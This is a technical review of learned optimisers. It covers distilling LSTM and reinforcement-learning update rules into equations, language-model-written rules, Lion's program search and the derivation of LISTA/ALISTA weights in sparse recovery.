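Zheng and colleagues also measured how much performance the equations kept. They meta-trained six LSTM optimisers on an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 50 and 20 units, fitted an equation to each, and ran the optimisers and their equations on a deeper classifier with layers of 50, 20, 20 and 12 units. "Extra training" in the table means the optimiser also learned to imitate other optimisers and trained on gradually harder tasks. The complexity score comes from one of the researchers' two metrics, which are explained in the next part.

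| Teacher | Inputs | Complexity score | Teacher's loss | Equation's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic LSTM | Raw gradients | 183 | 0.23 ± 0.13 | 0.33 ± 0.26 |
| Basic LSTM, extra training | Raw gradients | 221 | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| LSTM with Adam-style inputs | Two | 105 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
| The same, extra training | Two | 121 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Smaller LSTM | Two | 80 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
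| Smaller LSTM, more inputs | Three | 67 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

Every equation did worse than the learned optimiser it was fitted to. Replacing the optimiser with its equation raised the loss by 43% and 74% for the two LSTMs with raw gradients, and by 9% to 17% for the others. Extra training lowered the basic LSTM's loss from 0.23 to 0.19, but the equations fitted with and without that training both had a loss of 0.33.

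Most of the gaps are smaller than the spreads, and the table doesn't show how the spreads were calculated. A difference of 0.01 in one row means nothing by itself. But all six differences are in the same direction, so the equations probably lose some performance.

How much of each teacher's lead they keep is unknown, because the comparison includes no hand-designed optimiser.

### Measuring memory and complexity

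Zheng and colleagues use the fitted equations to define two metrics. The first, the temporal perception field, estimates how far back an optimiser looks. It is the average age of the gradients in the equation, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

temporal perception field = Σ |cᵢ| i / Σ |cᵢ|

For momentum, the average age is β / (1 − β), or 9 steps when β = 0.9. It was 25 steps for the basic LSTM, or 27 with extra training, and between 2 and 6 for the LSTMs with Adam-style inputs. An average age can't exceed 19 in a 20-step window, so the researchers presumably used a longer window for the basic LSTM.

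The other LSTMs can still use information from old gradients despite their low scores, because one of their inputs, m̂, is an average over many past gradients. Even an optimiser that uses only the last five values of m̂ draws on gradients from much further back.

The second metric, mapping complexity, is the complexity of the simplest equation whose error stays below a chosen threshold. Gradient descent scores 1. For momentum, the researchers estimate a score of ½i₀², where i₀ is the number of steps it takes a gradient's weight to fall to 5% of its initial value. With β = 0.9, i₀ is about 28 and the score is about 400, far higher than that of any LSTM in the table.

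Momentum has a higher mapping complexity than an LSTM, though few people would call it more complicated. The equations have no memory, so each old gradient has to appear separately in them, while momentum needs only one running total. Mapping complexity therefore partly measures how long an optimiser's memory is. It can also be too high because the search missed a shorter equation.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that optimisers with longer memories converge faster and that less complex ones transfer better to new problems. Six optimisers are not enough to establish either claim, and the pattern depends on which ones are compared. Extra training raised both the memory and complexity metrics, while Adam-style inputs lowered both, yet each change reduced the loss. The researchers present the metrics as a pilot effort.

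The complexity score had a practical use. The researchers write that because it was low for the LSTM with Adam-style inputs, they knew they could safely make that network smaller. The smaller version reached a loss of 0.09 instead of 0.12. Even an inexact equation can therefore help someone improve the learned optimiser it was fitted to.

### The ResNet-50 result

The best-known number in the paper comes from a larger test. Zheng and colleagues took the last teacher in the table and summarised its equation as

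update = −Σ Σ W γ tanh(x / γ)

The sums run over three input features and their recent values x, each with its own coefficient W. The features are Adam's update, a variant of it with adjustable exponents, and the newest gradient divided by √v. The tanh leaves small values almost unchanged and caps large ones at γ. So the rule is a weighted sum of Adam-like updates with soft clipping, and its R² against the teacher was 0.88.

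With this rule, ResNet-50 reached 95.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.31% for the best of twelve settings of gradient descent with momentum. This comparison doesn't show that the equation kept the teacher's performance, because the researchers never ran the teacher on ResNet-50, where the teacher needed too much memory. They had also retrained the equation's coefficients on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10, the problem used in the test.

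Another table in the appendix shows the effect of retraining. Before retraining, the rule reached only 91.3%, below all twelve settings of gradient descent. Retraining also improved the rules from two teachers that had trained on other problems, one from 93.8% to 95.3% and the other from 94.4% to 95.5%. The figures before retraining are the ones that reflect what the equations derived from their teachers, but without the teachers' own accuracy, it is impossible to tell whether the equations perform worse than the teachers did.

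The comparison with gradient descent is also weak. The gap of 0.09 points amounts to nine of the 10,000 test images. Retraining could adjust dozens of coefficients, while gradient descent was tuned over a grid of two momentum values, three learning rates and an optional schedule. The researchers also chose the equation's complexity partly by accuracy on this same benchmark. An equation of complexity 10 reached 93.5%, one of 100 reached 95.4%, and one of 200 reached 12.0%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. With the larger ResNet-152 on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, the rule reached 78.07%, compared with 80.26% for gradient descent with a schedule.

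The form of the equation did matter, because retraining can't make up for a bad one. Equations from the basic LSTM reached only 10.0%, 70.7% and 84.5% after retraining. But the good form consists mostly of Adam's components, which a person had supplied as inputs. A useful control, which Zheng and colleagues don't report, would put Adam's coefficients into the same formula and retrain them without any teacher. If that also reached 95.4%, the teacher would have contributed nothing to the result.

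They then used the rule, without retraining it, to fine-tune the language model BERT, and the rule beat AdamW, a close relative of Adam, on all six tasks. However, they tested AdamW at only one learning rate, 0.0005, which is about ten times the highest rate that people usually recommend for fine-tuning BERT.

The rule also saves less memory than its lack of a hidden state suggests, because it stores three features for each of the last 20 steps. That is 60 numbers per parameter, or about 5.6 GB for ResNet-50 at standard precision, compared with 0.2 GB for Adam.

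### Can a fitted equation explain the network?

Zheng and colleagues call their equations surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one and that people can study in its place. Critics object that a surrogate may match the original on the inputs used for fitting but differ from it on all others.

In the check on known optimisers, for example, the search replaced e^g with 1 + g in the fourth formula. The two are close at g = 0.1 (1.105 and 1.1) but far apart at g = 3 (20.1 and 4). The equation still had an R² of 0.98, presumably because large gradients were rare in the data. A network that trains less smoothly might produce many large gradients.

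The same problem has appeared in other kinds of network. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of transformers trained to complete code or match brackets agreed with the originals on familiar kinds of data, but less well on new kinds. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple surrogates to networks that predict numbers. Some had a high R² against the network but lost the accuracy that made it better than simpler models. Several did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

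The fitting data also determine what a surrogate describes, as *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) emphasises. Zheng and colleagues took their data from the teacher's own runs, so their equations describe the teacher along the paths it takes, but an equation run on its own soon takes a different path.

Even on the recorded data, several equations may fit about equally well. Zheng and colleagues ran the search on one basic LSTM with and without hyperbolic functions such as tanh, and R² was 0.54 and 0.53 respectively. One equation uses gradients up to four steps old and the other uses gradients up to seven steps old, so we can't tell from the fit how many steps of past gradients the LSTM uses.

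They also meta-trained the basic LSTM on three different problems and got three very different equations, only one of which resembles Adam. The LSTMs may have learned different rules, or the search may have picked different equations from a large set of mediocre ones. But for the smaller LSTM with three inputs, the equation kept the same form across problems and random seeds, which is a good reason to trust its general shape.

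People often reply that every useful explanation simplifies. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as opaque as the model, and that a simplified one is still valuable if people know where it differs from the model. Physicists routinely use idealised models this way.

This reply is convincing only if someone finds out where the departures are. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) describes a way to calculate, with a statistical guarantee, a region of inputs in which a simple linear surrogate is faithful. Nobody seems to have tried this on an optimiser, where the input is a whole history of gradients.

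One can also use the equation to predict what the teacher will do in new situations. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) proposes this as a measure of progress in interpretability, and *Position* (2026) recommends testing interpretations on shifted data that preserve the supposed mechanism but break other shortcuts. Learned optimisers suit such tests because anyone with the network can feed it any sequence of gradients.

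The equation for the MNIST optimiser makes at least two such predictions. Once the newest gradient is above 2, increasing it further should have practically no effect unless older gradients contribute strongly in the opposite direction. Changing a gradient from 25 steps ago, while keeping all later ones the same, should have no effect. Both tests would take minutes. If the second failed, the 20-step window would be too short, however high the R².

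People who only want a good optimiser can ignore the objection, because they can test the equation's performance directly. An equation may also do better than the model it was fitted to. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) describes a formula extracted from a network that had learned to predict a quantity in cosmology. On the training data, the formula's average error was 0.081, against 0.063 for the network. On a different kind of data, it was 0.089, against 0.142. Because the formula did so much better than the network there, it can't have been a good description of what the network did.

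The objection therefore applies mainly to claims about what an LSTM has learned. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a faithful explanation of a model doesn't establish how the natural phenomenon being modelled works. With a learned optimiser, the network is itself the phenomenon being explained, so a faithful equation would be enough to support a claim about it. Zheng and colleagues' equations for the LSTMs with Adam-style inputs may be faithful, at least on familiar problems, but their equations for the basic LSTM are not, because their R² is about 0.5.

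### Symbolic distillation since 2024

The closest successor, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, adapted the method to learned rules for reinforcement learning, though the method had trouble with rules that take many inputs. The paper used PySR, generated the input data in one large batch, and changed how to choose the equation. PySR can pick a compromise between accuracy and simplicity, but the equation that fitted the teacher most closely consistently produced better agents. This is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' test, where extra complexity was disastrous, because a more complex equation doesn't always fit new data better, and they saw the fit itself get worse at high complexity.

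Better software has made such experiments easier. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) present a package that fits equations to parts of any network written in PyTorch, the most widely used deep learning library. They replaced between one and seven layers of a language model with equations, which made the model 2% to 19% faster. According to their abstract, these models are among the best available compromises between speed and accuracy at their size. A learned optimiser is a much smaller network than a language model, so the package should work on one, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

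*OptScientist* (2026) also applies symbolic regression, but to a related problem. It learns what a decision-maker is trying to maximise and under what constraints, then turns both into equations. It picks the simplest equations among those that fit nearly as well as the best one. These equations describe the problem, whereas a distilled optimiser describes a way of solving it.

Other researchers produce equations without a network to copy, so the question of fidelity doesn't arise. Finkelstein and Brum (2026), in *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, searched directly for update rules made of familiar ingredients such as gradients and momentum. In 25 of 30 combinations of small benchmark and network, they found a rule that beat the best tuned standard optimiser, and in those 25 the error fell by 44% overall. The rules had no common form, and the researchers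 call for larger tests. A search that tries many rules on one small benchmark can easily find one that suits only that benchmark.

*SYMBOL* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to write the equations. The network generates a new update rule for each step while a gradient-free optimiser is running. People can read every rule, but how the network chooses them is as hard to interpret as the weights of an LSTM.

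## Comparing distillation with other ways to get a readable rule

Zheng and colleagues showed that a search program can turn some learned optimisers into equations, but they did not show whether this works better than other ways of getting a readable rule, such as asking a language model to write one. Goldie, Wang and colleagues made that comparison for reinforcement learning in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*. Equations did as well as networks when the learned rule had very few inputs, and failed when it had many.

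### The methods and the learned rules

Goldie and colleagues first meta-trained networks, mostly with an evolution strategy. They then used each network as the teacher for three copies: a network of the same size, one with layers half as wide, and an equation found by PySR.

They also tried a method that needs no teacher. They gave OpenAI's language model o3-mini (released in January 2025) a description of the inputs and a hand-designed rule with its score. The model proposed a new rule as code, received the rule's score and tried again. Such loops usually test tens of rules, while a program search tests thousands.

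The researchers fed the teacher artificial inputs and trained each copy to minimise the squared difference from the teacher's output. They regularly tested the network copies on the teacher's own training tasks and kept the version that performed best. They chose the equations by fit rather than by task performance, which puts them at a slight disadvantage.

| Learned rule | What it computes | Inputs | Memory |
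|---|---|---|---|
| Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO) | A penalty for changing the policy | r and A, in several transformed versions | No |
| No Features | Weight updates | 8 | No |
| OPEN, feed-forward | Weight updates | 20 | No |
| OPEN, recurrent | Weight updates | 20 | Yes |
| Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) | The agent's learning targets and policy update | 19 | Yes |

The No Features optimiser receives a parameter's value, its gradient and six running averages of the gradient. OPEN, an optimiser designed for reinforcement learning, splits the gradient and each average into a size and a sign, which turns these 8 inputs into 15. OPEN also receives the progress of training and of the current batch of data, the layer's depth, a measure of how active the neuron is, and a random number that helps the agent explore.

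The researchers meta-trained the rules without memory twice, once on the simulated robot Ant and once on four MinAtar games. LPG learned on small grid worlds, and for recurrent OPEN they used an existing trained network. They tested most of the rules on ten environments: four robots, the four MinAtar games, a pole-balancing task and a survival game called Craftax-Classic. They tested LPG only on the MinAtar games.

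Every test used 16 random seeds, but each rule came from a single meta-training run. The error bars therefore show how much agents vary under one learned rule, not how much the rule itself would vary if meta-training were repeated. The researchers plot scores divided by the teacher's average in the main text and raw scores for each environment in the appendix, but give no tables of scores. They compare the methods with each other but not with a separately tuned baseline, so readers can't calculate how much of a teacher's lead over such a baseline its copies kept.

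| Learned rule | Network copies | Equation | o3-mini's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Similar to the teacher | Similar to the teacher | Worse on familiar tasks, best on new ones |
| No Features | The smaller copy was sometimes worse | Poor, with invalid numbers on new tasks after MinAtar | Best on both |
| OPEN, feed-forward | Same size: slightly better on new tasks after MinAtar. Smaller: sometimes worse | Failed, with invalid numbers on new tasks after MinAtar | Failed |
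| OPEN, recurrent | Poor | Not tried | Better than the teacher on new tasks |
| LPG | Higher average on new tasks | Not tried | Not tried |

### Checking the equations for LPO

The appendix prints the equations, so anyone can check whether the penalties are valid, that is, never negative and both zero and flat at r = 1. The equation from Ant simplifies to

f = [ tanh(tanh²(log r)) + 0.98 (log r)² ] / D
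D = max( tanh(0.19|A|), max(0.50 − A, 1 − r, 0.53) / 1.28 )

The numerator is zero and flat at r = 1, and D is never below 0.41, so the equation is valid. The penalty for most good actions doesn't depend on how good they are, which is hard to see in the code. For any advantage between 0 and about 2.3, D stays at 0.41 unless r falls below 0.47. By contrast, the hand-written formula of Lu and colleagues hardly penalises small advantages.

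The equation from MinAtar fails the check because, for ordinary advantages, it contains the term tanh((r − 1)A / 1.74), which slopes near r = 1. As soon as a good action becomes more likely, the penalty cancels 57% of the push to make it more likely still. This gives the penalty a corner at r = 1, which the guarantees of Kuba and colleagues don't cover. Goldie and colleagues restricted the search to expressions in log r and r − 1 to favour valid penalties, but this doesn't ensure flatness. The teacher may have had almost the same corner, because LPO's design barely rules it out. Either way, the corner evidently did little harm, since the equation performed about as well as the other copies.

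### Eight inputs, then twenty

With the No Features optimiser, the equation from MinAtar was

update = ReLU( tanh( 0.00037 × [4.07 + m₀.₅ + m₀.₉ + m₀.₉₉ + m₀.₉₉₉ + 0.54g] ) )

where each m is a running average of the gradient and its subscript is the decay rate. This is a constant plus momentum with four decay rates, much like the behaviour that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found near fixed points. But ReLU prevents the update from ever being negative. If other code subtracts the average update from all parameters, a sensible rule remains. If not, small gradients leave every parameter moving by about 0.0015 per step in the same direction. From the settings in the appendix, a run on one of the robots has about 187,000 updates, so the total drift could reach 280. That would be enough to explain the invalid numbers.

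The teacher itself was weak here. After meta-training on Ant, it failed to learn, and no faithful copy could have repaired that.

Feed-forward OPEN was a better teacher, and PySR had a larger budget for it than for LPO, with up to 60 nodes per equation instead of 40. The equation from Ant was nevertheless

update = −0.00041 − 0.00014 × k × (random number)

where k lies between 0.76 and 1 and depends only on the size of one running average. Nothing in this equation indicates which way is downhill. A search that minimises squared error will settle on something close to the teacher's average output if it finds no better structure, and this seems to have happened here. The equation from MinAtar does use the sign of one average, but reversing that sign only changes the main term from 1.17 to 0.86 times its middle value.

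### Why recurrent teachers need hundreds of variables

Goldie and colleagues did not try to fit equations to LPG or recurrent OPEN. An equation would need a separate variable for every input at each past step. With the 20-step window that Zheng and colleagues had used, that makes 380 variables for LPG (19 inputs × 20 steps) and 400 for OPEN. An equation that used each of LPG's 380 variables just once, joined by operations such as addition, would need 759 nodes (380 variables and 379 operations). The number of possible equations grows exponentially with their length.

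A rule with running totals would need far fewer variables, but summarising the past is not enough to make OPEN easy to write down. Feed-forward OPEN already receives six running averages, and PySR still could not handle its 20 inputs.

### Network copies as a control

An equation may perform worse than its teacher because it is too simple, or because the copying went wrong, for example if the artificial inputs missed important situations. A copy the same size as the teacher helps to separate these causes, because it learns in much the same way as the equation but could in principle reproduce the teacher exactly.

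With feed-forward OPEN, the network copy of the same size kept the teacher's performance, but the equation did not. The data and the squared-error target were therefore good enough, and the problem was either the equation or the search for it. With recurrent OPEN, even the network copies performed badly, so a poor result from an equation would not have shown that using an equation was the problem.

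Those copies of recurrent OPEN had learned from sequences of 20 or 100 steps, while a MinAtar run has about 39,000 updates. LPG handles only 20 steps at a time, and both its copies scored higher on average than the teacher on new games, although the same-size copy's confidence interval overlapped the teacher's. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that generalisation had remained a problem for LPG, so better performance on new games is valuable. A copy that outperforms its teacher can't be exact, and small errors may have smoothed out behaviour that suited only the grid worlds.

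The control can't show whether no suitable equation exists or PySR failed to find one, because gradient descent trains the network copies, while PySR relies largely on random changes. One could test the search by giving it Adam's updates together with OPEN's 20 inputs. If PySR failed to recover Adam, its failure on OPEN would be little evidence that OPEN has no such equation. Zheng and colleagues ran tests of this kind on their own method, but Goldie and colleagues report none.

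### What the language model wrote

The rules from o3-mini are the easiest to read, partly because the model explained each one. For LPO on Ant, its best rule leaves a good action alone until log r exceeds 0.2, and a bad one until log r falls below −0.2. Beyond those limits the penalty is

f = |A| × (|log r| − 0.2)²

Differentiating this rule shows that the push on a good action weakens past r = 1.22 but never drops below 40% of full strength. The push on a bad action reverses once r is below about 0.6. This behaviour is close to the cautious optimism and rollback that Lu and colleagues saw in LPO's heat map, although o3-mini had no access to the network. Its training data may have included similar rules.

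Despite having the same broad features, o3-mini's rules did significantly worse than LPO on familiar tasks. In a log in the appendix, apparently from the Ant run, the model improved only slightly on its starting point, PPO, which scored 0.970. Its first proposal crashed, the corrected version scored 0.975 and became the best rule for Ant, and the next two scored 0.941 and 0.630.

For MinAtar, o3-mini's best penalty is zero whenever the advantage is negative, so nothing limits how far a bad action's probability can fall. Goldie and colleagues describe both of the model's rules as very similar and related to PPO, but PPO has such a limit, and a person can spot the difference in one line of code.

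The model's rules for feed-forward OPEN contain plain mistakes. The rule from Ant multiplies each update by 1 minus the layer's depth. The final layer has a depth of 1, so it would never learn. The rule also divides by the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001, which makes the step for a silent neuron about ten million times larger than for one with an activity of 1. The prompt may have contributed to this second mistake, because its example divided by the same quantity with no safeguard.

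At the start of training, the rule from MinAtar takes the square root of the gradient's size. This turns a gradient of 0.0001 into 0.01, which is a hundred times larger, but the learning rate had been tuned for ordinary gradients.

The main reason for caution about o3-mini's good results as an optimiser designer is that its rules for No Features and OPEN used a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, including the supposedly new ones. For plain gradient descent, the tuned values ranged from 0.00025 on the pole-balancing task to 1.17 on Space Invaders. The networks and the equations had to work in every environment without this tuning. With recurrent OPEN, o3-mini started from Adam and its best rule stayed very close to Adam, so its lead over the network on new tasks mostly reflects the performance of tuned Adam. The comparison on LPO is fairer because every method used learning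 rates tuned for each environment.

### Lion, a rule from direct search

A third route to a readable rule is to search over programs and train networks with each candidate. Goldie and colleagues left this out because it takes so many training runs, and because programs with different steps are hard to run in parallel on a GPU. The best-known result of such a search is Lion, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, found at Google:

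c = β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
θ ← θ − α [ sign(c) + λθ ]
m ← β₂ m + (1 − β₂) g

Lion's defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99. The λ term pulls the weights towards zero. Apart from that pull, every parameter moves up or down by exactly α at every step. Lion stores one number per parameter, while Adam stores two.

The search started from AdamW, written as a short program, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time, drawing on 45 mathematical functions. Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU chip. One search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only 20,000 to 30,000 had to be run because the rest duplicated earlier ones. In total, the work used about 3,000 TPU-days. Starting from AdamW seems to have mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues also tried more than two million random programs, and the best was far worse than AdamW.

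Lion is a simplified version of the winning program. Software first removed statements that had no effect on the result, which made up about 70% of an evolved program on average. People then deleted a clipping step and an arcsine because performance didn't drop without them, recognised m / √m² as the sign of m, and merged two running averages into one.

The last step of the hand simplification made the rule slightly less faithful to the original program. The program multiplies the old average by 0.899 and then by 1.109, which gives a factor of 0.997. Chen and colleagues round the two constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99. Old gradients therefore decay about three times as fast in Lion as in the original program, though this may not affect performance.

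Lion's lead over AdamW was largest on vision transformers. One with 87 million parameters reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW, but heavy data augmentation cut the lead to 0.65 points. On the convolutional network ResNet-50, the lead was 0.1 points. An ablation showed that Lion needs two separate decay rates, β₁ and β₂. With a single rate, the augmented transformer's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 79.5% or 79.9%, depending on the rate, which is below AdamW's 80.1%.

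Chen and colleagues also trained language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters on a large, high-quality dataset. They saw no difference in perplexity, the usual measure of prediction error, between Lion and Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory. They expect Lion to have no advantage over AdamW with batches smaller than 64.

Later reviews are also cautious. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the abrupt sign function can cause convergence problems in some models, and describes a variant that replaces it with a smooth arctangent. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) praises Lion as compact and easy to analyse, but warns that rules found on small tasks need especially careful testing across model sizes.

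### Do simple formulas generalise better?

Chen and colleagues simplified their programs partly on the intuition that simpler ones are more likely to generalise. Their own search is evidence against relying on this. In many runs, the programs kept improving on the small search tasks while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger, and in half of 50 runs this began early. These programs overfitted even though they were symbolic.

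PowerSign and AddSign, two update rules from an earlier automatic search, are also short, but they reached only 79.0% and 78.5% on the augmented vision transformer, below AdamW and all the other hand-designed optimisers in the test.

Another likely explanation for Lion's success is that Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger and kept only those that still beat the baseline. Researchers could select learned networks in the same way. Chen and colleagues do not claim that removing the superfluous steps by hand improved quality, only that quality did not drop.

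Contrary to Chen's intuition, Goldie and colleagues conclude that turning a network into an equation is unlikely to improve its performance. For LPO, copying often brought small gains on new tasks, but copying into another network did too, so the gains don't depend on having a formula. Goldie and colleagues' conclusion agrees with Zheng and colleagues' results on the deeper classifier, where all six equations did worse than their teachers.

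The best support for simple rules is o3-mini's performance on new tasks with LPO, where its learning rates gave it no special advantage. But o3-mini's rules are variations on PPO, which people have used on a great many problems. The rules probably generalise well because of that history, and an equation of the same length fitted to a network trained only on Ant doesn't have it.

### Language models after o3-mini

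Goldie and colleagues recommend asking a language model for a rule, rather than fitting an equation, whenever a good starting rule is available. They also suggest combining the two methods by giving the model a fitted equation as its starting point.

*OptScientist*, a 2026 system for designing optimisers (unrelated to the work on decision-makers' goals with the same name), addresses several weaknesses of this approach. Its paper argues that freely generated code is often invalid, unstable or hard to interpret. The system's agents must therefore write update rules in a restricted language, and a compiler rejects many faulty rules before any training. A compiler could catch a missing variable but might miss a rule that never updates the final layer, because that is valid code. The system produced RS-MR, an optimiser for transformers that combines row-normalised update directions with light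 global damping and soft gates that act block by block.

Copying famous algorithms is another weakness. To address it, *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) has a language model evolve whole update rules as code but bans several standard mechanisms, including the split between a policy and a value estimate that PPO relies on. A good rule found under this ban would be harder to dismiss as a variation on PPO.

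Researchers now study the need for a good starting rule in its own right, as the title of *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) indicates. This need also makes language models harder to compare, because a model that starts from tuned Adam and changes little will look good whatever its abilities.

It is still unclear whether current models would change the 2025 ranking. They write much better code than o3-mini, so they would probably avoid mistakes like the ones in its rules for OPEN, and the ranking seems most likely to change there. This part of the study would be easy to repeat, because each rule takes only tens of training runs and the prompts are public. A fair repeat would give every method the same tuned learning rates and include the unmodified starting rule as a baseline.

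A better language model would not make PySR any better at handling 20 inputs. It could propose the form of an equation for PySR to fit, but the rules it wrote itself would still not be copies of a teacher. Even if those rules outperformed OPEN, they would not explain how OPEN works.

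## Deriving the learned weights mathematically in sparse coding

Fitting equations to a network's outputs worked poorly for optimisers with many inputs. Researchers had more success with proofs in sparse recovery, a much narrower kind of problem. They eventually replaced a learned solver that had up to six million trained parameters with one that had three, with little or no loss of accuracy in the published tests. These solvers look for a signal instead of a network's weights, but they are also learned optimisers because their update steps come from training on many example problems.

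### Sparse recovery and ISTA

In sparse recovery, someone has measurements b of an unknown signal x* and wants the signal back:

b = Ax* + noise

The signal x* is a list of n numbers, most of them zero, and the measurements b are a list of m numbers, with m smaller than n. The matrix A, called the dictionary, describes how the signal produces the measurements, and its columns all have length 1. Infinitely many signals fit b, but if x* has few enough non-zero entries, those entries can usually be found.

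A common approach, the LASSO, is to minimise

½‖b − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖₁

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries, a penalty that favours zeros. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) does this by repeating one step:

x ← η( x + (1/L) Aᵀ(b − Ax) )

Here L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. The expression inside the outer brackets is a gradient descent step. The soft-thresholding function η then moves each entry towards zero by λ/L, and sets entries with magnitude below λ/L to zero.

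For a dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and the signal x* = (0, 0, 1), the measurements are (0.6, 0.8) and L is 2. With λ = 0.2 and a start at zero, the first gradient step gives (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), and soft-thresholding by 0.1 reduces this to (0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The second iteration gives (0.18, 0.29, 0.42). The two wrong entries take 21 iterations to reach zero, and the third settles at 0.8 instead of 1 because the penalty shrinks it. A smaller λ would bring it closer to 1 but would remove the wrong entries more slowly.

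### From algorithm to network

An ISTA step can also be written as

x ← η( W₁b + W₂x )

with W₁ = Aᵀ/L and W₂ = I − AᵀA/L, where I is the identity matrix. This looks like a layer of a neural network, so a fixed number of steps makes a network with that many layers. Treating an algorithm this way is called unrolling. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, unrolled ISTA and trained W₁, W₂ and the thresholds by gradient descent. They called the result Learned ISTA, or LISTA. All its layers shared the same matrices, and its training target was the LASSO solution, which a slower conventional solver had computed beforehand.

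Gregor and LeCun tested LISTA on small patches of photographs. With signals of 400 entries, LISTA had a squared error of 2.45 after one iteration. FISTA, a version of ISTA with momentum, had an error of 22 after one iteration and needed 35 iterations to match LISTA. Gregor and LeCun explain that LISTA only has to work on patches like those it trained on, whereas FISTA has to work on any input. They also warn that LISTA is not guaranteed to converge if it runs for more iterations than in training.

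In a simpler one-layer network, they trained the shape of η as well. The learned curve was very similar to soft-thresholding, the function ISTA already uses, but with slightly rounded corners.

### Why the two matrices have to match

Xiaohan Chen, Jialin Liu, Zhangyang Wang and Wotao Yin then simplified LISTA step by step in three papers. They started from a LISTA in which each layer has its own matrices, and studied versions trained to recover the true signal x* instead of the LASSO solution.

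In *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) began by deriving conditions that LISTA must meet to converge. Suppose there is no noise, W₂ stays bounded, and the outputs converge uniformly to x* for every signal of limited size with at most s non-zero entries, where s ≥ 2. Then, as depth increases, W₂ must approach I − W₁A and the thresholds θ must approach zero.

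The proof relies on doubling the signal. Once the output has practically reached x*, another layer has to leave it there. For the non-zero entries, this means

(I − W₂ − W₁A) x* ≈ −θ sign(x*)

The same must hold for the signal 2x*. That doubles the left side but not the right, because the signs stay the same. Both sides must therefore be practically zero.

If one imposes this relation on every layer, a single matrix W per layer is enough:

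x ← η( x + Wᵀ(b − Ax) )

Chen and colleagues also checked the relation in a trained 16-layer LISTA whose matrices were free to differ. The mismatch between the matrices fell towards zero in the later layers, as did the thresholds. This is evidence of fidelity, since the derived relation describes a pattern that emerged in training without being imposed.

### Why the error shrinks so fast

Their second result is that, with suitable matrices and thresholds, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every layer (linear convergence). ISTA is generally slower until its set of non-zero entries stops changing.

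To see why, we can choose W so that each column wᵢ has a dot product of exactly 1 with the matching dictionary column aᵢ, and dot products as close to zero as possible with the others. The largest of these other products is the overlap, μ. Before thresholding, each entry then equals its true value plus interference from errors in the other entries. If all the errors add up to e, the interference is at most μe.

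Now set the threshold to μe. Entries that should be zero stay at zero, because the threshold removes all their interference. Each of the s other entries is wrong by at most the interference plus the threshold. Adding up these errors gives

new e ≤ (2s − 1) μ e

The error therefore shrinks in every layer as long as s < (1 + 1/μ)/2. Bounded noise adds an error that extra layers can't remove.

In the example above, the best W has an overlap of 0.71. With thresholds that follow this rule, the two wrong entries never appear, and the third entry goes from 0.29 to 0.49 to 0.64. After 21 layers, its error is below 0.001, whereas ISTA's stays above 0.2. But the rule depends on the size of the remaining error, which can't be calculated without x*. The proof uses the worst-case error over all allowed signals, and in practice the thresholds are learned during training.

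The papers' own experiments far exceed the limit on s. They use 250 measurements of signals with 500 entries, about 50 of them non-zero. WᵀA then has a rank of at most 250 but 500 ones on its diagonal, which forces at least one off-diagonal entry to have an absolute value of 0.045 or more. So even with the best possible dictionary, the proof covers only signals with at most 11 non-zero entries. The theory explains how the method works and suggested good designs, but it doesn't guarantee the published results.

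### Computing the matrix in advance

In this argument, W matters only through its products with the columns of A. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALISTA*, concluded that it doesn't have to be learned, and that one matrix can serve all layers:

x ← η( x + γ Wᵀ(b − Ax) )

Training only has to find a step size γ and a threshold for each layer. Finding the matrix with the smallest overlap is slow, so Liu and colleagues minimise the sum of the squares of all the products, still requiring each column of W to have a product of 1 with its partner. This problem splits into one for each column, and a little calculus gives the answer:

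wᵢ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ / ( aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ )

They prove an upper and a lower bound on the error for the noiseless case. The upper bound requires the same condition on s as before and gives linear convergence as long as γ stays within a certain range. The lower bound assumes that the non-zero entries are randomly placed with uniformly distributed values, and that the layers never produce a false non-zero entry. Under these assumptions, with high probability, no choice of matrices and thresholds can converge faster than linearly.

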